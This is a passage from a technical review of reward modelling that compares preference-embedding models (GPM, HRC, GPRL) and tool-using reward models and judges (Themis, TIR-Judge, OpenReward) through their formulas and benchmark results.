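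The KL penalty also weakens the argument about divided populations. The score-maximising policy in that example writes only A because it has no penalty, even though the scores of A, C and B are close, at about 0.03, 0 and −0.03. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, and a starting model that writes each response equally often, the trained policy would write A 54% of the time, C 30% and B 16%. This is less even than the equilibrium, but the policy still writes all three responses regularly.

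Developers can also address the dependence on sampling by collecting new labels and retraining the reward model as the policy changes, as Ziegler and colleagues did. This takes more annotation time and would not stop a policy from moving around a strong preference cycle. It may be enough if such cycles are rare, but existing evidence does not establish whether they are. The five-labeler example is harder to dismiss because the verdict can reverse even when there is no cycle and every labeler is consistent.

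The advantages researchers have measured for pairwise models may have little to do with cyclic preferences. For example, the preference model of Dong and colleagues gained most on reasoning, where most pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer and cycles are unlikely.

### Preference games in 2026

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) lists several successors to Nash-MD, including MPO, INPO and EGPO. These improve the algorithm but still maximise the average win rate. Horwitz and colleagues object that an average can hide serious failures. Suppose one response beats every opponent with probability 0.55, while another beats half of them with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.15. Both have an average win rate of 0.55, so they are equally good under this objective.

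Their risk-sensitive games replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure is the average over the worst half of the opponents, which is 0.55 for the first response and 0.15 for the second. The two players' adjusted payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so training might have required holding a second trainable policy in memory. Horwitz and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary for a broad class of risk measures, because a single policy playing against itself can still find the equilibrium.

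In the experiments, the risk-adjusted policies had better safety results, with no statistically significant drop in preference win rate. The main version of the method guards against unfavourable opponents, not against disagreement between people. A preference model may predict 50% for a pair because everyone is indifferent or because half the annotators strongly prefer each response, and the prediction is the same in both cases. The general framework can also apply a risk measure across groups of annotators, but this requires win probabilities for each group.

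## GPM and the use of a vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues designed their preference embedding model, GPM, to represent cycles like a pairwise preference model while using no more passes than a scalar model. GPM processes one response at a time and outputs a short vector for it, called a preference embedding, instead of a single number. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into a win probability.

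### The formula

In the smallest version, response i has a vector with two entries, (a_i, b_i). Its score against response j is

s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

and the probability that i beats j is σ(s(i, j)). The score is therefore the log-odds of a win, log[P / (1 − P)]. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are a difference between two scores. Here they are a difference between two products, each of which combines an entry from one response with an entry from the other.

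Swapping the responses gives a_j · b_i − b_j · a_i, the same quantity with the opposite sign. The two win probabilities therefore always sum to one, so GPM satisfies antisymmetry without a second pass. It also can't have a position bias, because the network processes each response in a separate text.

Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of entries, and each pair defines a plane. With k planes, the score is

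s(i, j) = Σ λ_l(x) · (a_il · b_jl − b_il · a_jl)

where the sum runs over the planes l = 1 to k. A small extra component computes the weights λ_l(x), which are never negative, from the prompt x alone. A plane can therefore count for more on some prompts than on others. Zhang and colleagues expect different planes to capture qualities such as helpfulness or creativity, but the training labels only record which response won, so nothing ties a plane to a particular quality.

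GPM rotates the first response's vector by a quarter turn in every plane, then takes its dot product with the second response's vector to get the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that any linear operation that preserves a vector's length and reverses the score's sign when the responses swap places must have this form, up to a choice of axes.

GPM also scales every vector to length 1, which makes training more stable and bounds the scores. If all the weights are 1, a score can't exceed 1, and no win probability can exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73. During training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid, which raises the limit to σ(10) ≈ 0.99995.

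GPM computes the vector with a small head on the last token's hidden state, so it uses almost the same compute as a scalar model. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 forward passes, and each of the 120 pairwise comparisons then needs only a few multiplications.

### From a line of scores to a circle

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second entry of every vector is 1. With vectors (r_i, 1) and (r_j, 1), the score is

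s(i, j) = r_i · 1 − 1 · r_j = r_i − r_j

This case uses vectors of different lengths. With unit length and a single plane, each response is instead a point on a circle. If response i lies at angle θ_i, its vector is (cos θ_i, sin θ_i), and the score becomes

s(i, j) = cos θ_i · sin θ_j − sin θ_i · cos θ_j = sin(θ_j − θ_i)

A response therefore beats every response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. On a short arc, the sine of an angle is nearly equal to the angle, so the model behaves much like Bradley-Terry. On a longer arc, the log-odds are no longer additive. With A at 0 degrees, B at 60 and C at 120, A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 0.87 each, but A also beats C with log-odds of 0.87, where Bradley-Terry would require 1.73.

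Moving the three responses 120 degrees apart produces a cycle:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The score of A against B is 1 · 0.87 − 0 · (−0.5) = 0.87. B against C gives (−0.5) · (−0.87) − 0.87 · (−0.5) = 0.87, and C against A gives (−0.5) · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87. Each response beats the next with probability 0.70, or more than 0.999 when the scores are divided by 0.1.

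A single plane cannot represent the cycle of A, B and C together with a fourth response D that beats all three. Everything D beats must lie within the half-circle ahead of it, and the vectors of a cycle do not fit in a half-circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows that a second plane solves the problem. For example, A, B and C can keep their positions in the first plane and share the position (1, 0) in the second, with all entries divided by √2 to restore unit length. If D has the vector (0, 0, 0, −1), it beats each of the others with log-odds of 0.71, while A, B and C still form a cycle with log-odds of 0.43.

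### Earlier models of intransitive games

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trace the mathematics behind GPM to the economist Peter Fishburn, who in the early 1980s used antisymmetric functions of two options to describe intransitive preferences.

Researchers who rank players in sports and online games arrived at similar formulas. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, describe an early extension of Bradley-Terry that gives each player two numbers, and the more recent Blade-Chest model by Chen and Joachims. Blade-Chest gives each player a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence, and computes

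s(i, j) = blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i

If the blade vector holds the a entries and the chest vector the b entries, this is GPM's score with all weights equal to 1. Duan and colleagues generalise it by learning the antisymmetric matrix that combines the two players' vectors and adding a separate term for each player's strength. In game theory, Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018 and 2019 how to split a game into a part that ranks the players and a part made of cycles. Zhang and colleagues credit this work with results similar to their own main theorem.

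GPM computes each response's vector from the text, whereas the game-ranking models learn each player's vector from that player's past matches. GPM can therefore compare responses that nobody has labelled, while the game-ranking models cannot predict results for a player with no past matches.

### What the expressiveness theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM can reproduce any antisymmetric table of log-odds between n responses if each vector has 2n entries. In their proof, the a entries of response i are all 0 except for a 1 in position i, and its b entries are −1/2 times its log-odds against each of the n responses. Each of the two products in the score of i against j then contributes half of the required log-odds.

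This construction is a lookup table in which each vector stores the response's result against every other response. The vectors therefore need more entries as the number of responses grows, but the heads in the experiments have only 2 to 8. A second theorem reduces the requirement to n entries for n responses when n is even, so 8 entries are enough for any preferences among 8 responses, but 16 responses can require 16. The unit-length constraint makes little difference to this argument, because one extra plane, in which every response has a b entry of 0, can bring all the vectors to the same length without changing any score. The weights can then compensate for scaling that length to 1.

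Predicting only which response wins each comparison can take fewer vector entries than reproducing the exact probabilities. One plane, which takes two entries per vector, is enough for any odd number of responses spaced evenly around a circle, where each response beats the half of the others that lie ahead of it. More complicated patterns need more planes.

Huang and colleagues claim a stronger limitation, that for any fixed vector size there is some cycle that GPM cannot represent together with a response that beats all its members. However, their proof assumes that each member of the cycle has the same position in every plane, which GPM does not require. Their own two-plane construction puts the same kind of cycle in one plane and leaves the other free for the response that beats them all.

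The theorem also doesn't establish whether a network can find suitable vectors. GPM computes each response's vector without seeing the other response, so it has only one of the two advantages of joint reading. It can represent cycles, but it can't compare the text of two solutions to find the digit that differs.

### RewardBench and a stronger baseline

Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on about 80,000 comparisons from Skywork's collection, starting from Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the smaller model, GPM averaged 82.29 on RewardBench, compared with 74.85 for Bradley-Terry. With the larger one, GPM averaged 91.90, compared with 90.56.

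Huang and colleagues later retrained both designs, using GPM's published code and the same data source. They tested vectors with two and four entries.

| Starting model | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 entries | GPM, 4 entries | Best GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 (6 entries) |
| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 80.99 (2 entries) |
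| Llama 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.90 (8 entries) |
| Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.14 (2 entries) |

The GPM scores are similar in both studies, but the 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scored almost 5 points higher in the second, so most of the original gain at this size seems to come from a weak baseline. One possible cause is that Huang and colleagues also divided the Bradley-Terry scores by 0.1, a setting that Zhang and colleagues list only for GPM. With the stronger baseline, GPM leads by 1.23 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.68 at 8 billion. The lead at 8 billion is about the size of the sampling error.

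The same models gave mixed results on RewardBench 2. At the smaller size, GPM with two entries scored 0.61 points below Bradley-Terry, and GPM with four entries scored 0.47 points above it. At the larger size, both versions of GPM scored slightly below Bradley-Terry.

In the original 8-billion-parameter results, the best GPM scored 5 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on Chat, or 18 of the 358 pairs, but 1 point lower on Reasoning, where the Bradley-Terry model beat GPM at every vector size. By contrast, the pairwise model of Dong and colleagues gained most on Reasoning, as one would expect if that gain came from reading two solutions side by side, which GPM doesn't do.

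RewardBench can't test whether GPM's gains come from representing cycles. No response appears in enough of the benchmark's pairs to form a cycle, so some set of scalar scores could rank every pair correctly. GPM might do better because its scores are bounded, because its weights depend on the prompt, or because a vector is easier to train than a single number.

Average accuracy would be a poor way to detect cycles even if the test data contained them. In an example from Duan and colleagues, five players have eight pairings, and a transitive model predicts the wrong winner in two of them. Those two pairings account for only 6 of the 96 matches, so the errors lower the model's accuracy only from 66.7% to 64.6%.

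### Testing the weights and the unit length

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues trained GPM with and without the prompt-dependent weights and the unit-length constraint. These are the RewardBench scores averaged over the four vector sizes:

| Version of GPM | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt weights and unit length | 81.0 | 91.7 |
| Prompt weights only | 81.6 | 90.5 |
| Unit length only | 80.5 | 90.9 |
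| Neither | 81.0 | 91.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that unit length consistently improves models with prompt weights. Their results support this for the 8-billion-parameter model, where it helped at every vector size. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it helped only with six entries and lowered the score with two, four and eight. The full design beats the version without unit length or prompt weights by 0.6 points in the larger model and not at all in the smaller one, so the basic formula accounts for most of GPM's performance. Adding prompt weights without unit length lowered the larger model's score to the level of Bradley-Terry.

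With a single plane, the weight can't affect which response wins, since multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The weight can still affect what the network learns, because it changes how confident the model is on each prompt.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a simpler version that replaces the prompt weights with one scale for the whole model and uses unit vectors with 16 entries. Five such models, each based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with a reference judge on 74.1 to 75.2% of comparisons. Averaging their predictions raised agreement to 75.7%.

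### Perfect accuracy on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues had to construct cyclic preferences to test GPM on them directly. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several responses to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They selected groups of three responses and judged each pair in a group by a different criterion. For example, response A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. They left out one of the four criteria at a time, which gave four datasets with 216 to 363 examples each.

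GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry models scored 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 66.7% is a more useful reference point for the Bradley-Terry scores than the 50% expected from guessing, which Zhang and colleagues use. Three of the Bradley-Terry models came within about 5 points of 66.7%.

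The result confirms that training can find the circular arrangement that the formula allows. It is weak evidence about how the models would handle new text, because they trained for 50 epochs and the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. It also doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic, because nobody who read the three responses preferred them in a circle. The cycle appears only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. A regression model with one output for each criterion could represent all the ratings behind these labels without cycles.

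Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats the other three on every selected criterion. The models first learned to recognise this response, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle, except for GPM with two entries, which failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts. With four entries, GPM could represent both patterns, but it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than the hybrid model that Huang and colleagues propose.

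### Policies that write longer answers

A policy needs one reward per response, so GPM's comparisons have to be combined. Zhang and colleagues did this in two ways. One was SPPO, which uses each response's average win probability within a group. The other was their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses the average log-odds:

L = [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − ŝ(y) / β]²

Here ŝ(y) is the response's average score against the group, π_t is the policy at the start of the round, and β controls the size of the update. Log-odds keep growing as probabilities level off near 1. Win probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give SPPO almost the same target, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

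The average log-odds are easy to compute because the formula is linear in each vector, so a response's average score against a group equals its score against the group's average vector. In the cycle of A, B and C, the average vector is zero, so all three responses get a reward of zero. GPO gives each response a single reward that is a linear function of its vector, much as a scalar head would, except that the weights change as the policy's responses change.

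Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each method and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rate is how often, on average, a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024. They fit a statistical model of how the judge's choices depend on differences in length, then use it to estimate the win rate the policy would have if its answers were as long as the reference answers. A policy whose raw win rate is well above its length-controlled win rate has probably benefited from writing longer answers.

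These are the results after the third round. The lengths are probably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit, although Zhang and colleagues label them as tokens.

| Training method and reward model size | Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
| SPPO, 2B | GPM | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
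| GPO, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 44.20% | 42.21% | 2,151 |
| GPO, 2B | GPM | 48.25% | 37.74% | 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
| SPPO, 8B | GPM | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |
| GPO, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| GPO, 8B | GPM | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

GPM gave a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled one in all four settings, and its answers were 17 to 65% longer. The length-controlled win rate was already lower in all four after the second round. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

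Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may favour thorough answers that address several aspects of a prompt, so the extra length could partly reflect quality. The MT-Bench scores provide little evidence for this. After the third round, the policy trained with GPM scored lower than the one trained with Bradley-Terry in three of the four settings. The policy with the longest answers fell from 8.03 before training to 7.54, which looks more like over-optimisation than thoroughness. When Zhang and colleagues changed GPO to correct for length and trained for one round, the length-controlled win rates were nearly identical, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry.

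The retrained models of Huang and colleagues also performed about equally well. They used SPPO to train a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. After three rounds, GPM's length-controlled win rate was 40.25% against 40.08% for Bradley-Terry with the 2-billion-parameter reward models, and 41.14% against 40.56% with the 8-billion-parameter ones. GPM's answers were only 6% and 2% longer, so using vectors does not inevitably lengthen answers as severely as in the original experiment.

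### Adding a scalar score to the vector

The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues, HRC, gives each response both a scalar score and a vector:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + (GPM score of i against j)

In HRC, the scalar score is meant to represent overall quality, and the vector to represent cycles. Two heads on the same transformer produce them in one pass. GPM could reproduce this design by using one plane for vectors of the form (r, 1), but HRC includes the scalar score explicitly and exempts it from the unit-length constraint.

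On RewardBench, HRC scored 82.20 at 2 billion parameters and 91.99 at 8 billion, 1.21 and 0.85 points above GPM in the same study. Huang and colleagues also point to HRC's lead on the Ties section of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally valid. All scores on that section are multiples of 1/102, so HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry appears to be two prompts for the smaller model and one for the larger.

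The two parts of the model separate quality from cycles less completely than the theory assumes. If the average vector is zero, the vector part gives each response an average score of zero against all the others, so it describes only cycles. In a trained 2-billion-parameter model, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part also ranks some responses above others.

Huang and colleagues then trained policies with a version of SPPO that changes the balance between the two parts. In round t, it multiplies the scalar part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t:

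| Round | Multiplier for the scalar part | Multiplier for the vector part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

This schedule raised HRC's length-controlled win rate from 43.00% to 44.75% with the 2-billion-parameter reward model and from 40.62% to 41.90% with the larger one. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the vector part, lowered the win rate with the larger model to 38.66%.

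Huang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of learning general quality before finer distinctions. But training ended after three rounds, with the vector part still at less than half its normal strength, so the best policies learned mainly from the scalar score. Doubling that score also makes the win probabilities more extreme. They did not report results for a Bradley-Terry model with the same multipliers, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the more extreme probabilities alone.

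### Keeping the planes apart during training

Umer and colleagues think earlier methods waste GPM's vectors by adding up the scores from all the planes before computing the reward. If scores in one plane vary much more than in the others, the policy can raise its reward by improving in that plane alone. Their method, GPRL, computes each response's average score in each plane, subtracts the group's mean in that plane, and divides by the standard deviation. It then combines the planes using the prompt weights.

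Suppose a longer response and a more accurate one have average scores of 0.60 and −0.60 in a plane that mostly reflects length, and −0.05 and 0.05 in one that reflects accuracy. Adding the scores with equal weights gives the longer response 0.55 and the more accurate one −0.55. If each plane is normalised separately first, the scores become 1 and −1 in the first plane and −1 and 1 in the second, so both responses total zero. The drawback is that normalisation also magnifies small differences that are only noise.

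GPRL also monitors each plane's share of the variation between responses. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of any plane that is too dominant and strengthens the KL penalty.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained either by GPRL, with a three-plane GPM, or by GRPO, an algorithm similar to RLOO, with a Bradley-Terry reward. After three epochs with 8-billion-parameter reward models, GPRL had a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO. GPRL's answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 in length against 1,893, and its MT-Bench score was 8.33, compared with 7.69.

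The number of planes made the largest difference. With one plane, GPRL reached only 44.21%. Normalising all the planes together lowered the score by about 4 points and made answers longer again, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.67 points. Part of the lead over GRPO also comes from the choice of checkpoint, because the GRPO policy had peaked before the third epoch and then declined. A developer would normally keep the best checkpoint.

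These results are the strongest evidence so far that a vector can give a better training signal than a single score. They don't show that representing cycles matters, because GPRL reduces each plane to an average score per response before it updates the policy. Several scalar scores for different qualities, normalised in the same way, might work just as well. Umer and colleagues did not test this, and they used only one starting policy and one preference dataset.

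## Themis and reward models that call tools

All the designs so far judge a response using only the input text and the network's weights, which is not enough for some questions. Multiplying two long numbers takes a chain of intermediate results, but a scalar model has a fixed number of layers to compute them in and generates no text to record them in. Tracing a short program can take thousands of steps, far more than a transformer has layers. The weights contain nothing about events after the training data ends, so the model can't check a claim about last Tuesday's weather in Sydney.

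*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model that can call tools a human labeler could use, such as a calculator or a search engine. Themis starts from Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and has seven tools available. It still judges one response at a time and gives it a single score.

### From a thought to a score

Themis reads the question and the answer, then continues the text in five stages:

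1. **Thought:** the model writes whether it needs a tool and what for.
2. **Action:** it names the tool and writes the input.
3. **Observation:** a program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. **Rationale:** the model writes what the evidence implies about the answer.
5. **Reward:** a scalar head turns the last hidden state into a score.

The model can repeat the first three stages if it needs several tools. Because the head reads the end of the whole trace, the score can depend on the tools' results as well as the question and answer.

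In one example, Karlee has 100 grapes and three-fifths as many strawberries. She gives each of two friends a fifth of each fruit, and the question is how much fruit she has left. The answer correctly gives 60 strawberries at the start and 12 for each friend, but it miscalculates 60 − (2 × 12) as 34, so its total is 94 instead of 96. Themis sends all six equations in the answer to the calculator, whose output shows that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34. The rationale then identifies the final answer as wrong too, and the head produces the score.

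The source dataset marks every equation in its solutions, so Themis only has to copy them into the calculator. The calculator checks the arithmetic, but not whether the equations are the right ones for the problem. An answer that left out the second friend would contain 100 − 20 = 80, 60 − 12 = 48 and 80 + 48 = 128. These are all correct, so Themis could catch the mistake only in its rationale.

### The combined loss

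Themis has to learn both to write traces and to score answers, so its loss has two parts:

L = L_rank + α · [Σ_t (L_tool(t) + β · L_obs(t)) + ω · L_rationale]

The first part, L_rank, is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the terms in brackets are next-token losses. L_tool covers the thought and the tool call in round t, L_obs covers the tool's result, and L_rationale covers the rationale. Li and colleagues set α to 1, and set β and ω to 0 or 1 to turn their terms off or on.

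The ranking loss can teach Themis to score a finished trace but not to write one, because gradients do not pass through the choice of a word. Themis learns to write traces through the text-prediction terms, which train it to imitate recorded ones.

If α is 0, only the Bradley-Terry loss remains, so the model does not learn to write traces. It is then an ordinary scalar reward model whose head reads the end of the answer. Li and colleagues trained their main baseline this way, also from Vicuna-7B.

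### A dataset written largely by GPT-4

The training data had to include recorded tool calls as well as pairs of answers, so Li and colleagues built a dataset called TARA. It has 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items, each with a question, a right answer and a wrong one. Most questions and right answers came from existing datasets. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, along with the thoughts, tool calls and rationales, while people ran the tools and recorded the results. The researchers then removed traces with invalid formats, failed calls or more than three rounds.

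The wrong answers to the code questions were programs that a code model wrote and that failed the tests. The calendar and weather questions came from templates. For these, the tool supplied the right answer, and a small change to it produced the wrong one. The web search questions came with pairs of answers from the WebGPT comparison dataset.

These are the pairwise accuracies of the two 7-billion-parameter models after training on all the tools together:

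| Tool | Source of questions | Training items | Test items | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | GSM8K | 877 | 154 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Code interpreter | HumanEval, MBPP | 486 | 189 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Translator | MLQA | 1,682 | 300 | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Google Search | WebGPT comparisons | 3,932 | 134 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Wikipedia search | Natural Questions | 5,399 | 284 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
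| Calendar | Templates | 320 | 106 | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather | Templates | 476 | 158 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Calendar, then weather | Templates | 432 | 144 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| All | | 13,604 | 1,469 | 75.6 | 93.3 |

(The paper lists 166 calendar test items, but only 106 is consistent with the total and the accuracies.)

### Where the 17.7 points come from

Themis judged about 260 more test items correctly than the baseline, and about 172 of them were translation items. Without the translation items, the baseline scores 86.4% and Themis 93.9%, so Themis's lead shrinks from 17.7 percentage points to 7.5.

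The baseline's translation score is also suspicious. A model that didn't understand the languages should get about half of the 300 items right, but the baseline got only 101. That is far too few to be bad luck, so the baseline probably learned a pattern from the training pairs that favored the wrong answer in the test pairs. Reversing its choices on these items would raise its translation accuracy to 66.3% and its overall score to 82.3%.

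Other scores are suspiciously high. The baseline has no access to weather records, yet it chose the right weather report 83.5% of the time. Knowledge of typical climates could help a little, but even BERT-Large, a much older and smaller network, reached 80.4%. BERT-Large also matched the 7-billion-parameter baseline's 94.2% on the calculator items, and it is unlikely to be checking the arithmetic. The wrong answers probably contain other clues, although Li and colleagues tried to remove these by matching the format of right and wrong answers. TARA scores therefore understate how badly a model without tools would do on subtler errors, while the questions in TARA favour a model that has the right tool for each.

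Themis did worse than the baseline only on web search, where its accuracy was 64.9% against 72.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the varied sources of the questions, which include Reddit. The difference is only 10 items out of 134, which could be chance, and when they trained a separate model for each tool, Themis scored 76.1% on web search and the baseline 65.1%. But these questions also differ from arithmetic, where a calculator can show that an answer is wrong. Search results can't establish which of two long explanations people prefer.

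Themis showed smaller gains on other datasets. When the researchers added general preference data to the training mix, Themis scored 69.5% on a larger WebGPT test set, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 77.6%, compared with 72.3%. After training on TARA alone, Themis was right on only 55% of a small sample of HH-RLHF pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

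### Do the tool results matter?

Li and colleagues tested whether Themis relies on its tools' output by altering that output. If the weather tool had reported sun and the answer agreed, they changed the report to rain, which made the answer wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the scores usually followed the altered report. This is the intended behaviour, but it means a faulty tool can cause Themis to score answers incorrectly.

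Removing parts of the loss had a small overall effect and a large one on the questions that need two tools:

| Version of the 7B model | All items | Calendar, then weather |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | 93.3 | 99.3 |
| No loss on observations | 90.9 | 73.5 |
| No loss on rationales | 89.3 | 68.7 |
| Without tools | 75.6 | 81.3 |

In the second row, the tool results are still in the text but the model isn't trained to predict them, so the row doesn't show what happens without tool results. The two-tool questions account for the whole drop in this row and about three-quarters of the drop in the third row. Both versions did worse on these questions than the model without tools, perhaps because a mistake in the first call carries over into the second.

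Themis also sometimes makes poor decisions about when to use a tool. Given a question about the fight-or-flight response, it wrote that it didn't need one, then called Google Search anyway with an empty query. The search returned a dictionary definition of the word "none". Themis ignored this in its rationale and criticised the answer for not addressing part of the question.

A larger gap in the experiments is that Li and colleagues did not train a model that writes out its reasoning without calling tools. Themis differs from its baseline in both respects, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

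### How Li and colleagues counted the 32% win rate

Li and colleagues trained one policy with Themis as the reward model and another with the ordinary scalar model, using PPO and questions from TARA. People then compared the two policies' responses to 200 test prompts in four domains and recorded wins, ties and losses. The average win rate for the policy trained with Themis is given as 32% in the abstract and "+32%" in the main text.

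The 32% could be the share of wins or the share of wins minus the share of losses. If it is the share of wins, the remaining comparisons might be 40% ties and 28% losses, which would be a narrow lead. If it is the difference, the result might be 50% wins, 32% ties and 18% losses. The plus sign suggests the second reading, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the losses. Both policies were also trained on questions chosen to suit the tools, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests.

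### Learning to use code by reinforcement learning

Themis learns by imitating GPT-4's traces, so its training never tests whether a different tool call would have worked better. Several later judges instead run tools during training and receive a reward for the right verdict.

Simply giving a capable model a tool and instructions is less reliable. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that this approach helped most on difficult coding tasks and somewhat on long factual answers, with mixed results on advanced mathematics. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a code interpreter for comparing responses. The model's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness, the set of problems with verifiable answers, but fell from 93.4%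 to 90.1% on RewardBench.

Their own model, TIR-Judge, learns when to write and run Python. It has no scalar head and gives its verdict as text, either a score for one response or a choice among several. The reward for each attempt during training is

R = C · (0.1 + 0.9 · V)

where C is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, and V is 1 if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A wrong verdict therefore earns nothing, a correct one with faulty code earns 0.1, and a correct one with clean code earns 1. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, V is 1 only if the judge doesn't call a tool at all. The judge's choice of when to use code thus partly reflects a rule set by the developers.

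In one test, the prompt was to write a letter in all capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted 58 Os in response A and 60 in response B. The program also found lowercase letters in B, so TIR-Judge correctly chose A. Its starting model, Qwen3-8B, tried to count by reading and got 23 for A and 20 for B. It then chose B for having more Os, even though its own count for B was lower.

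The table shows how accurately three versions of Qwen3-8B compared responses on PPE Correctness:

| Type of problem | Without code | With code, no extra training | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Programming | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
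| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

Access to code alone made almost no difference on average. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose most on instruction-following tasks, which a program can often check, and least on science questions, where the difficulty is often knowing the relevant facts. TIR-Judge-Zero learned without traces from a stronger model. A version that first imitated 10,000 traces from Gemini averaged 73.0, so the imitation that Themis depends on was unnecessary here.

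Xu and colleagues also trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off, a control missing from the Themis experiments. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. Some of the improvement in the table therefore comes from the training, but the tool adds to it on tasks suited to code.

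Unlike Themis, TIR-Judge does not learn to predict the tool's output, which it can get by running the program. Xu and colleagues exclude the output tokens from the loss because they found that this makes training more stable and prevents the model from memorising results.

### Learning to search

The answers in TARA average about 50 tokens, so a single tool call can often check the main claim. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that searches Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical articles to compare answers of about 600 tokens. To get labelled pairs without annotators, they had a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and labelled the answer written with the document as better.

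Their 7-billion-parameter judge chose the right answer in 91.3% of test pairs built this way. RM-R1, a judge that reasons in text without tools, reached 68.0% after further training on the same data. But the better answers came from the same kinds of sources their judge can search, so it may succeed by finding a document that one answer closely follows. On two outside benchmarks, their judge averaged 78.5%, barely higher than RRM-7B, another judge without tools, which averaged 78.1%. Its lead over RM-R1 was larger, partly because Hu and colleagues measured only 68.3% for RM-R1 on RewardBench, while Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same model.

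Tool use in the experiments also depended heavily on the reward. When rewarded only for correct verdicts, the judge stopped searching and guessed from its own knowledge. When it was also rewarded for choosing a suitable tool, even if its verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. Hu and colleagues solved this by rewarding the choice of tool only when the verdict was correct.

Hu and colleagues used the search-trained judge to choose DPO training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on these pairs modestly raised the policy's average accuracy on three knowledge tests, from 45.9% to 48.0%. Pairs chosen by RM-R1 raised it to 47.1%.

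### A score at the end of a long check

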